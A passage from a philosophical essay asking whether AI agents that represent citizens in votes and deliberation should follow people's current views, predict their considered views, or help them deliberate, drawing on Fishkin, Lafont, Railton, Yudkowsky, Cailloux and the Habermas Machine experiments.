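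Lafont also denies that free consent is enough. People who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy merely because they can withdraw the authority later. She cares about continuing control over the content of decisions, and Maria has less of that control if the agent can discount her objections as uninformed.

The argument is strongest when every agent votes on predicted considered views. A mini-public replaces the public's views with the considered views of a few hundred people. A legislature made up of these agents would govern the whole country according to views people are only predicted to reach, without including even a few hundred citizens who had actually thought the matter through.

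### Fishkin's reply

Fishkin argues that people can follow a mini-public without doing so blindly, because a well-run one shows why its members changed their minds. In 2011, participants in a deliberative poll in Japan considered whether to replace the state pension, which current workers pay for, with individual funds that workers would invest themselves. Support for the switch fell from 69% to 29%, and Fishkin says this was clearly because participants did not want to bear the investment risk of their own retirement. People who did not take part can understand that reason and decide whether it applies to them.

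Fishkin also points out that a government has to act on some reading of public opinion. It can use ordinary polls, which mostly record impressions of headlines, or a poll of people who have thought about the question. If a jury voted both before and after a trial, nobody would convict on the first vote. He agrees with Lafont that it would be better if everyone deliberated, and has proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which citizens would be paid to do so. Until then, he regards the deliberative poll as a second-best solution. Lafont also accepts second-best solutions, but only if they bring people closer to governing themselves, and she thinks that asking the many to follow the few moves them further away. Fishkin replies that her own proposals rely heavily on the right to challenge laws in court, which hardly anyone will ever use.

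Fishkin seems to have the better argument about which poll a government should learn from, but it doesn't follow that an agent may change Maria's vote. The jury's second vote carries authority because the jurors sat through the trial. If a court instead sent them home, predicted from their profiles how each would have voted after hearing the evidence, and convicted on that basis, the verdict would lack that authority. A deliberative poll also leaves people free to cast their own ballots, so Maria can read that 60% of a well-informed sample rejected the ban and still vote for it.

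### A formal test for a representative

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of what a good representative does. They consider it too strict to require that an agent say exactly what the person would have said in every situation, because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If Maria would have written that phones ruin children's sleep and her agent writes that they keep children up at night, the group will probably reach the same decision. The same test is also too lax, in their view, because it is applied to each remark separately, and small errors can add up over several rounds of discussion.

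Their alternative looks at where the process ends up. A representative succeeds if the decision mechanism, meaning the procedure that turns people's contributions into a result, produces an equally good outcome with the agent as it would have produced with the person. Let π describe how the real participants would behave at each stage and π′ describe the same group with one or more agents substituted. Let τ be the mechanism, ω the final outcome and *Q* a function that scores the outcome for each participant. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

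*R*(π, π′) = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω) | π, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π′, τ] ).

E is the average over everything left to chance, and *L* measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum is the widest gap across the mechanisms and scoring functions under consideration. Jarrett and colleagues call this quantity "representativity", although a lower figure is better and zero is perfect. Different outcomes count as equivalent if they score the same.

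The researchers tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote a critique of the mediator's draft statement, and the mediator then revised it. The data cover 1,662 of these exchanges and 2,290 people. The researchers trained language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critiques, and tested them on people and questions not in the training data.

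Each agent received the question, the draft, the opinion its person had already written on that question, and what the person had written about other questions. The writing on other questions helped a good deal, and agents that received only demographic details instead did much worse. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique made the same point, while the smaller model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

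The researchers then replaced the real critiques with the agents' and had the mediator rewrite its revised statement. A separate model estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. Estimated agreement fell significantly with untrained agents but little or not at all with trained ones, even when they replaced everyone in the group. Another model judged how closely the new statements resembled the originals. The weakest agent scored only 13% below the maximum when it replaced one person, and 30% below when it replaced the whole group.

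The small effect of replacing one person is a reason for caution about the test. Jarrett and colleagues think the effect is small because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. If so, an agent could completely misstate a dissenter's view without changing the outcome. A national vote on the ban is a more extreme case, since one ballot will almost never change the result. Maria's agent could vote either way and produce the same outcome as Maria would have. The formula can rule this out only if the mechanisms considered include some in which her vote is decisive.

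The agents in the study also had a fairly small task. They wrote only the critique, after the person had already given an opinion on the same question, and no participant said whether the agent's words were acceptable. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They intend their agents for simulating decisions, so that designers can improve a procedure before using it, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for their decisions.

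### Which Maria would have taken part?

The equal-outcome test requires an agent to have the same effect as the person it replaces. Taking part can change a person's mind, so the test may not always favor current views, although it seems to.

In a simple ballot, Maria would vote yes, so the agent passes the test by voting yes. Now suppose the same decision goes to an assembly that spends a weekend on it before voting, and Maria would have left opposed to the ban, much as many people in Dallas left with different views on immigration. To produce the result her presence would have produced, the agent must predict her change of mind and vote no. The same test therefore requires the agent to follow her current view in the first case and her predicted considered view in the second.

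The model that Jarrett and colleagues use partly allows for this. A participant's behaviour depends on what has happened so far, so Maria can respond differently after reading a good argument. However, her preferences over outcomes are fixed from the start, and the score depends on them. If she begins by wanting the ban and ends by opposing it, a defeat for the ban scores badly by her first opinion and well by her second, and the formula has no rule for choosing between them. One solution is to treat her fixed preferences as something deeper, such as wanting her children to be safe and the state to stay out of family life, and her opinion on the ban as a guess about how to get those things. The formula then works, but the agent has a justification for setting aside what she says.

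*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question with the same ambiguity, on how important it is that agents change their mind only when the person they represent would. Someone could consider this very important because she wants her agent to stick to what she told it, or because she wants it to listen to the other agents and be persuaded whenever she would have been.

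A defender of current views can reasonably answer that the agent should check with the person it represents. Burke couldn't consult his distant voters in the middle of a debate, but Maria's agent can send her a new argument when it comes up and ask whether it changes her view. If she doesn't reply, the agent keeps to her last answer. This makes the rule workable in an assembly, but it interrupts Maria, and her agent will sometimes repeat a position she would have abandoned if she had been there.

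### Opinions made up on the spot

All of this assumes that Maria has a current view to follow. The political scientist Philip Converse gave reasons to doubt this kind of assumption in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He studied surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business. The answers fitted a model in which a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if at random. An agent that voted according to one of those random answers would be giving political weight to chance. The control groups in the Meta forums also gave unstable answers, which suggests that some of their members lacked a fixed opinion too.

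Some political scientists blame the survey questions instead. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions make steady opinions look unsteady, and that the instability shrinks a great deal once researchers allow for this. According to *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, Arthur Lupia goes further and holds that most people use simple cues, such as who supports a policy, to reach the opinions they would reach if they knew much more. If he were right, current and considered views would rarely differ, and the choice between them would hardly matter. Fishkin and Luskin answer that deliberative polls show otherwise, and the size of the changes in Dallas supports them.

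An agent can follow people's current views without inventing views for them. If Maria's answers change from week to week, her agent should record that she has no settled opinion, and it can then ask her again or abstain. Predicting her considered view won't avoid the problem if the prediction relies on the same changing answers. But AI Frontiers describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of items, and an agent that acted only on its owner's real opinions would abstain on most of them. The case for acting on current views is therefore much stronger for the ban, which parents have argued about for months, than for the details of a procurement law.

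### Preferences adapted to poor options

A stable view can still be a poor guide to what someone wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have. Suppose a tenant who uses a wheelchair has lived for years on the third floor of a building without a lift. Her landlord has refused to install one so often that she now says she doesn't mind staying in. When the tenants' committee votes on how to spend its money, her agent correctly reports that she would rather have the hallway painted, and so helps to keep her indoors.

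This objection is harder to answer than the one about unstable opinions, because asking the tenant again will produce the same answer. But Elster noted that an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change, so the agent could ask what she would choose if voting for a lift guaranteed that it would be installed. If she still prefers the paint, overruling her would require a standard that doesn't come from her, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences count as adapted. The people judged to have adapted preferences would mostly be poor or disabled, or have spent their lives being refused things, and they have particular reason to distrust a system that discounts what they say.

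Views reached after deliberation may also be shaped by what people have got used to. A weekend of briefings might show the tenant that lifts are affordable, or she might stay resigned to living without one. A prediction based on her past choices would rely on choices she made without a lift. Still, a defender of current views should admit that an agent serves her badly if it only ever repeats her first answer.

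### Questions that shape the answer

Maria's view may also depend on how her agent asks for it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that preferences depend on the setting in which people express them, and that no method simply records them. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, and a public vote makes them answerable to others. The two can give different results, and neither is the people's real will. The parent in Low and Duys's example leans one way when asked about children's mental health and the other way when asked about the powers of the state. If both answers are sincere, the parent doesn't yet have a single view that an agent could promise to follow.

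Revel and Pénigaud would reduce the problem by letting people answer open questions in their own words, and they rate the framing in their proposed system as "none". That seems too optimistic. If an agent asks a parent how worried they are about children's mental health, the question steers the parent towards the ban even if the parent can answer freely. Somebody would also have to choose which arguments and other people's experiences the system offers.

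For a vote on the ban, a simpler remedy is for the agent to ask Maria the question as the ballot words it before asking anything else. Official wording can be slanted too, but it is slanted the same way for everyone. Without such a rule, two parents with identical opinions could end up on opposite sides because their agents opened the interview differently.

The objection applies to considered views as well. Organisers have to write the briefing and choose the experts, and a prediction of what Maria would conclude starts from the same interview. Revel and Pénigaud accept that the problem is general, and conclude that AI tools that summarise what whole groups think can help people understand one another but should not produce binding decisions. If the same caution applies to one person's agent, it counts against letting the agent cast Maria's vote at all, whichever of her views it follows.

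When a decision has no fixed wording, the agent could ask both questions about the ban and show Maria that her answers conflict. She would have to decide whether her worry about children's mental health outweighs her dislike of state interference. Her answer would then be her current view, but she would have deliberated a little to reach it.

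## The case for acting on the views people would reach

Maria wants a social media ban because she thinks it would help her children sleep properly and protect them from bullying. If she is wrong, an agent that votes for the ban would be following her stated view but working against her aims. People who want the agent to act on the view she would reach after deliberation think it should serve those aims.

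The philosopher Donald Hubin describes the same problem in financial advice. A friend who knows little about finance wants to make as much money as she can on the stock market, and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. Hubin knows that its stock will crash. He writes that it would be perverse to tell her to buy it because she believes in it. She asked how to make money, and acting on her mistaken belief would lose it.

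Voters have less reason than investors to correct such mistakes, because a single vote almost never decides an outcome and studying an issue takes time. Maria might study a few issues properly each year. On the rest, an agent that followed her current views would be acting on her impressions of the headlines.

This is also a reply to the argument from equal standing. An agent acting on considered views would probably change the night-shift worker's vote more often than the professor's. But if the professor has had time to find out which policies serve her aims and the worker hasn't, their equal votes already do more for the professor. An agent that voted as the worker would after a free weekend would narrow that gap.

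### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have worked out this idea most fully in theories of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the main version to John Stuart Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among its supporters. They hold that a person's good depends on her own desires, though not always the ones she has now. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. She wouldn't want the marriage if she knew what it would be like, so on this view it wouldn't be good for her.

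In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. Maria may want the ban mainly because of one terrible news story. If that desire faded once she had properly taken in how rare such cases are and how a ban would work, it would fail Brandt's test.

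Railton's version turns the better-informed self into an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagined turning a person, A, into A+ by giving him full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, A+ must say "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. This step matters because the two selves have different needs. A Maria who knew everything about social media would have no use for a briefing on it, but she could still want the real Maria to read one.

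Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him and milk wouldn't, and would want his actual self to want clear liquids. On Railton's analysis, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he wants milk.

These are mostly theories of a person's own good, but people also vote for the good of others. Maria could conclude after a weekend's study that the ban would help her own children but harm isolated teenagers who have friends only online, and vote against it for their sake. An agent that considered only Maria's own good would miss this. To apply these theories to voting, their defenders have to ask what she would conclude about the ban given all her concerns.

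### From one person to the public

Fishkin makes a similar claim about a whole population when he takes a deliberative poll to show what the public would think under good conditions. Nearly all of the public took no part in the poll, so anyone who accepts his claim already accepts an inference about people who never deliberated. An agent that predicts Maria's considered view makes the same kind of inference about one person. This is harder because the agent has to be right about her, while a poll can be right about the public and wrong about thousands of individuals, as long as the errors cancel out.

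In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to AI far more powerful than a voting agent. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so similar to today's Fred that people simply say he wants box B. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer asked how to program a safe AI, he would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went.

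Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. He also suggested three measures of how far to trust the extrapolation, and they fit Maria's case well.

Spread is how unpredictable the answer is. It would be high if Maria might end her weekend on either side of the question. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would resent the ban if it passed but also resent not having it if it failed. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it; at a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument; and at a long distance, she wouldn't understand it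 at all.

When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. An agent voting for Maria could abstain or follow her current view. He set a stricter limit for people helping their friends. They should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should not override him.

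By this standard, an agent could vote against Maria's current view if learning a single fact would change her mind, such as that the bill requires every adult to upload a passport. A change that takes a weekend of briefings and discussion looks more like a medium distance. Yudkowsky would allow a superintelligence to go that far, but he thought a person could usually go only a short distance and still claim to act for someone else. A voting agent built on today's technology falls between the two, and its predictions may also be unreliable, which was his reason for caution.

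### Views that survive counter-arguments

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) gives an exact meaning to the vague phrase "what Maria would think after deliberating." Cailloux and Meinard want an analyst's advice to a client to rest on the conclusions the client would hold after considering every relevant argument and counter-argument.

They start from a set of arguments, *S*. Some arguments support a proposition, such as "the ban should pass", and some trump other arguments, which means that they make them ineffective. Maria herself decides which arguments do this. She may decide differently on different days, depending on her mood and on what else she has in mind. An argument is decisive if no argument in *S* ever trumps it, whatever state of mind she is in. A proposition *t* is justifiable for her if

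there is an argument *s* in *S* such that *s* supports *t* and *s* is decisive.

Her deliberated judgement consists of all the propositions on the topic that are justifiable in this sense.

Suppose Maria supports the ban because it would help children sleep. An opponent replies that websites would have to collect everybody's identity documents, and Maria thinks this defeats her argument. She then learns that a phone can confirm a person's age without revealing who they are, and nothing she could hear would shake her confidence in that. She can now combine these points into a longer argument that a ban would help children sleep without exposing anyone's documents. If nothing else in *S* trumps this argument, the ban belongs to her deliberated judgement. If *S* didn't include the point about phones, the objection about documents might stand, and the ban would then lack a decisive argument.

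The result therefore depends on which arguments *S* contains. Cailloux and Meinard allow a pragmatic version of *S*, which contains the arguments available around the time of the decision, and an idealistic version, which contains every possible argument, including those nobody has thought of yet. They expect practical work to use the pragmatic version. Under that version, a deliberated judgement can change as new arguments appear, and the analyst will still know only some of the arguments in *S*.

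Under this definition, a person's deliberated judgement can also include both yes and no. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of a person who has two equally credible weather forecasts, one for rain and one against, and knows nothing else relevant. If Maria's arguments were balanced in this way, she would have no single considered view for an agent to follow.

An analyst can ask Maria whether one argument defeats another, but her answer shows only how things look to her at that moment. Cailloux and Meinard prove that such questions can still identify her deliberated judgement under four conditions:

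- She wavers over whether one argument defeats another only if some further argument can defeat the first of them.
- When a decisive reply disposes of an objection, some improved version of the original argument escapes that objection and attracts no new ones.
- No argument faces infinitely many objections.
- No chain of objections runs on forever or in a circle.

A model of Maria is correct if it can answer each objection to the conclusions it supports with a reply she accepts, and each argument for the conclusions it rejects with an objection she accepts. The first condition is demanding, since a person who wavers because she is tired would fail it. But the method is useful to someone who wants to act on considered views, because Maria's own reactions can prove the model wrong.

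*Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (Cailloux, 2023), a set of slides for a later talk, defines deliberated preference using sequences of arguments. An argument is now decisive for an option if the person chooses that option after every sequence in which the argument comes last or second to last. It must convince her when she hears it and still convince her after any one reply. The option it favours is her deliberated preference. Two options can't both have a decisive argument, because she would have to choose both after hearing one argument right after the other. If no argument is decisive, she has no deliberated preference.

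This version makes it easy to see how the order of arguments can change a person's conclusion. In Cailloux's example, a teacher is considering the flipped classroom, in which pupils typically study new material at home and practise it in lessons. He favours it if he hears argument 1 and then argument 2, but rejects it if he hears them the other way round. Neither argument is decisive for him. A weekend that happened to present them in one order would produce a clear answer, which an observer could easily mistake for his considered view.

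Nobody can make the teacher forget the arguments he has heard and then hear them in the other order. Cailloux shows that, as a result, whenever there are at least two arguments, observation can never verify a theory that lets us infer people's deliberated preferences from their reactions. At best, the theory can survive attempts to refute it.

### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists have tried to estimate informed opinion without presenting arguments to anyone. Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus did it for policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). The estimates are often called enlightened preferences.

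The method uses an ordinary survey that records people's opinions, their backgrounds and how much they know about politics. The researcher fits a statistical model in which opinion depends on background, knowledge and the interaction between them, so that learning more can affect parents and non-parents differently. The researcher then sets each person's knowledge to the highest level, leaves their background unchanged, and uses the model to predict their opinion.

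Here is a small example with invented numbers. Let *P* be 1 for parents and 0 for everyone else, and let *K* be knowledge of the issue from 0 to 1. Suppose a survey gives this formula for the percentage of people who support the social media ban:

support = 68 + 12*P* − 20*K* − 15*PK*

Maria is a parent, and her knowledge, *K*, is 0.4. For people like her, the model gives 68 + 12 − 8 − 6 = 66% support. With *K* raised to 1, it gives 68 + 12 − 20 − 15 = 45%.

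| Illustrative figures | Support at knowledge 0.4 | Support at knowledge 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 66% | 45% |
| Non-parents | 60% | 48% |
| Everyone, if a third are parents | 62% | 47% |

A clear majority for the ban becomes a narrow majority against it. Bartels found smaller effects in real elections. Across six presidential elections, he estimated that a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Althaus found that the public's views on many policies would also be quite different if everyone were equally well informed.

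All of this depends on the doubtful assumption that less informed people, if they learned more, would come to think like informed people of similar background. A parent who already cares about privacy may read up on the ban because of that concern, and Maria wouldn't necessarily come to share it by reading the same articles. Researchers can adjust the survey results for age, income and education, but not for every difference that makes some people follow politics and others ignore it.

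Knowing more about politics is also different from deliberating. Well-informed citizens often know and share their party's views, and John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people who pay more attention to politics divide more sharply when their leaders disagree. But when Democrats and Republicans deliberated for a weekend in Dallas, they learned more and moved closer together. A model fitted to ordinary surveys could therefore predict more division where deliberation would reduce it.

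The method causes another problem when an agent uses it to cast one person's vote. In the example, 45% of fully informed parents would support the ban. An agent that voted for the more likely answer would vote no for Maria, and so would the agent of every other parent like her. Non-parents' agents would also vote no, so the ban would get no votes even though 47% of the public would support it in the model. Agents could avoid this by voting at random with the right probabilities, but few people would accept a random choice as their considered view. Information about Maria's own reasons would help, and an AI representative that has interviewed her has much more of it than a survey does.

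### Why should the informed view count?

Suppose the agent could correctly predict what Maria would want after deliberation. The philosopher David Enoch asks, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), why anyone who thinks a person's good depends on her desires should prefer her informed desires to her actual ones. As Sobel explains the argument, people replace the battery in a watch because they want it to show the correct time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason to replace it. Similarly, it makes sense to improve Maria's judgement if there is a right answer about what is good for her and better judgement would make her more likely to find it. But then the right answer is what matters, and her desires are only evidence of it.

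A serious problem for the position is that it would let a better-informed agent ignore Maria's view and act as a trustee. Lafont makes a similar point about expert panels.

Sobel replies that information also shows a person what she is choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, and her liking still settles the matter. Maria's support for the ban could likewise be a response to an imagined ban that no teenager can get round and that requires nothing of adults. If she were informed, she would be responding to the actual bill.

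This answer is incomplete for politics because it justifies only the parts of deliberation that teach Maria about the options.

It doesn't obviously justify hearing from people who disagree with her, or discussing the ban in a mixed group. Both may help her notice facts and consequences she had overlooked, but they can also change what she cares about, and nothing in the ice cream test corresponds to that change.

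### Different routes and different selves

Sobel had earlier criticized this family of theories. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, he questioned whether one person could be fully informed about all the lives open to her. To know what a life is like, she might have to live it, and living one life would change how the next struck her. Her final preference could then depend on the order, just as the teacher's did.

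Connie Rosati raised two related objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One is that the adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. When a blunt woman lists her friends' faults, her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how they feel. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

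Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may not be a coherent person. To compare a life of close attention to others with a life of complete insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would. Anyone flexible enough to do that might lack a settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu partly answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motivations. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser.

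Zhuang makes a similar point with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. A fully informed David would love music and want his actual self to go. Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David any reason to attend if he feels nothing for music. Railton could answer that the informed David must advise the actual David as he is, and so wouldn't send him to a festival he would hate. But this reply works only if the informed David's new tastes don't affect his advice.

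Small changes in the question can also produce absurd advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a man whose strongest wish is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was. If his brilliant adviser were asked what he would want in the man's position, the adviser would want to die because he would have lost most of his intelligence, even though the man himself has lost none. One fix is to have the adviser suppose that he has always been in the man's condition. Anyone who instructs an agent to imagine an informed Maria would need to word the instruction just as carefully.

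The discussion under the same post includes a case more directly relevant to deliberation, in which learning all the facts about snails somehow causes people to want to count blades of grass. The post's author thinks this new desire would have no authority, because nothing about snails is a reason for it. Maria's view of the ban could change in a similar way if she took a liking to a woman in her discussion group and drifted towards the woman's opinion without hearing a good argument for it. An accurate prediction of what Maria would say on Sunday would include that drift. If the agent left the drift out, it would be predicting what she ought to conclude, and somebody would have to decide which influences were good reasons.

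Another difficulty is that a decision can change the preferences by which people judge it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers people who would prefer the other life whichever one they chose, so their preferences give no stable standard for comparing the two. Parents might likewise come to resent a ban if they lived with it, but want one if they didn't. With more information, Maria's agent could learn that regret was likely either way, but it still wouldn't know which of those later preferences to follow.

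### A weekend instead of full information

Most of these objections concern an adviser who knows everything. A defender of considered views can drop that adviser and specify something modest, such as a weekend with balanced materials, a mixed group and experts to question. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much information as a person can take in.

The modest version has clear advantages. After a weekend of deliberation, Maria still has the same children and much the same character. She could explain to her Friday self why she had changed her mind, and her Friday self would probably understand. Thousands of people have been through such weekends, so there is evidence about what happens to their opinions, whereas nobody has ever observed a fully informed person.

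The order of the arguments still matters, and the Scottish wind farm juries suggest that the other participants may matter too. The agent could partly address this by predicting the outcome of many reasonable versions of the weekend, varying the group and the order of the arguments. If Maria ended up opposed to the ban in 19 out of 20, the details of the weekend would hardly matter. If she did in only 11, Yudkowsky's measure of spread would be high, and the agent would have no good reason to depart from what she says now. This is probably the best form of the proposal, though the agent would still follow her current view on many close questions, and 20 predictions from one biased model could all be wrong for the same reason.

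The modest version also loses an argument that supported full information. A person who knew everything could say that no further fact would change her mind. Maria can't say that on Sunday evening, because another month of study might bring her back to supporting the ban. The deliberation stops after two days only because people have jobs and organisers have budgets. Those are sensible reasons to end a meeting, but they don't explain why her predicted Sunday view should override her actual Friday view when her equally hypothetical view a month later might agree with Friday's.

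Yudkowsky proposed letting people's own wishes decide how their wishes should be idealised. Maria could tell her agent in advance to act as she would after a weekend with a balanced briefing and people from all parties, and to ignore anything she would conclude merely because she was tired or wanted to be liked. She would then have set the standard herself, but she might choose a different one if she knew more about how such weekends work. Asking what she would choose after deliberating about it raises the question of how that deliberation should be run. At some point the agent has to treat an instruction she has actually given as final.

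## The case for helping people deliberate for themselves

An agent that helps Maria study the ban and then votes as she decides never has to overrule her. She can check the vote as easily as one based on her current view, and she has had the chance to find out whether the ban would do what she wants.

People who favour this option also think that deliberating has value for the person who does it, apart from the vote that results. Even if an agent predicted Maria's conclusion perfectly, she would miss out on that value by not deliberating herself.

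### A view of her own

Suppose Maria spends the weekend thinking about the ban and decides against it because age checks would make every adult hand over identity documents. When a neighbour asks why she changed her mind, she can explain. A month later the government drops the document requirement, and she realises that her main objection has gone. Now suppose she hadn't thought about the ban, and her agent had correctly predicted the same vote. She couldn't answer the neighbour, and the news about documents would mean little to her, since as far as she knows she has always supported the ban. Maria holds the view behind her vote only in the first case.

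Attending a citizens' jury doesn't guarantee this. Some people probably leave with an opinion they copied from the most persuasive person at their table, and they would struggle with the neighbour's question too.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, give a fuller account of what people could lose by sending a language model in their place. They judge such systems by six values that democratic procedures serve:

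- **Equality:** everyone has an equal say in controlling political power.
- **Authorisation:** those who use power get their authority from the people and answer to them.
- **Participation:** taking part in politics is part of a good life.
- **Conciliation:** people with opposed interests can find compromises, and the losers can see that they lost fairly.
- **Transformation:** people change their preferences by dealing with one another.
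- **Collective intelligence:** a decision draws on what many different people know.

Lazar and Manuali accept that a good agent might follow a person's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the experiment is worth running. Their objections apply even if the agents work well. They argue that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to a machine, and that agents working from existing preferences may never come up with the new proposals that people active in public life do.

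The first part of Lazar and Manuali's argument about transformation is that these systems survey people once and then treat their preferences as fixed. They say that asking people repeatedly could solve this, and Habermolt already lets its users revise what their agents say. The second part, which is harder to address through design, is that people whose agents talk for them never meet those who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing a dispute from an opponent's side, and changing because of that exchange, is valuable in itself. Even a perfect prediction of Maria's considered view would not give her that experience.

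They also doubt that the losers would accept a decision made through such agents, because nobody can inspect how a language model combines people's opinions. This is a good objection to having a model write the group's verdict, but a weaker one to the vote on the ban, where each agent casts one ballot and anyone can count the ballots.

The argument from participation also has a limit. Maria will never take part in most of the decisions that affect her, so an agent that votes on a procurement law in her name doesn't replace anything she would have done herself. But she does lose something if the agent goes to the tenants' meeting she used to attend. Low and Duys concede that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process. They want agents to represent people who are left out of decisions because convening them costs too much, not to replace people who already take part.

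### Help that leaves the work to the person

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has tried to work out which kinds of AI help preserve this value. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) name seven capacities that people exercise when they deliberate: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean being willing to share feelings, put up with conflict and take in other people's experiences. They argue that an agent that stands in for a person gives that person no chance to use any of these capacities.

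Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill it supports after the tool is gone, as people who train on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It is competitive if the skill declines. By this test, a calculator is competitive with mental arithmetic, although they point out that it also frees people to do harder mathematics.

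The simplest help is a briefing. Information packs for assemblies tend to be long, and people with more time and education are more likely to read them. An AI can translate the same material or turn it into a podcast or video. Chwalisz and colleagues would keep human experts in charge of the evidence. They would let an AI narrow participants' questions down to a manageable number for the experts, as long as the participants think of the questions. They object when an AI weighs the competing arguments and gives people the result.

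An AI can also ask for reasons. Cartographer, an app by the Japanese group Plural Reality, asks people what they think and what they don't yet understand. If Maria told it that she wanted to protect children, it could ask what she wanted to protect them from, and whether something in her family's experience had led to the worry. At assemblies in Japan, members have used the app alone after hearing an expert and before talking in small groups. Each table then looks at everyone's answers on a shared screen, so the discussion doesn't start from the most confident speaker's view. One of the app's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns that such a tool can put words in people's mouths, because the order of its questions and the wording of its summaries affect what they say.

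Raising counter-arguments takes more judgement. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest a tool that detects when a group is settling on a conclusion without having answered a strong objection. The agent could do the same for one person. If Maria said that a ban would help isolated teenagers, the agent could tell her that some of them have friends only online and ask whether that changes her view, but it would have to leave the answer to her.

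Help of this kind can improve a conversation without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to people in divisive political conversations online. Users could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, but their policy positions didn't change. People can understand the other side better and still disagree with it, though this may disappoint someone who wants agents to act on better-informed opinions.

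Chwalisz and colleagues have little direct evidence for their classification. They say nobody has tested what people can do once most of these tools are taken away, so they reason from how each tool works and call for ways to measure the seven capacities. One of the four also co-founded Dembrane, a company whose software they use as an example of good practice. Their most useful distinction may be between chores and deliberative work. Participants lose almost no practice at deliberating when a tool transcribes or translates for them, and the little they lose when it writes a first summary may be worth it if they then argue over that summary. At a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, 40 people deliberated in seven languages, and each received a summary in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it.

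### Mediation by the Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with AI mediation is the Habermas Machine. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it, a group of about five people works through a question in roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, typically a paragraph of about 65 words.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the most promising. The rule ensures that near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
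3. The members rank the drafts they are shown, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
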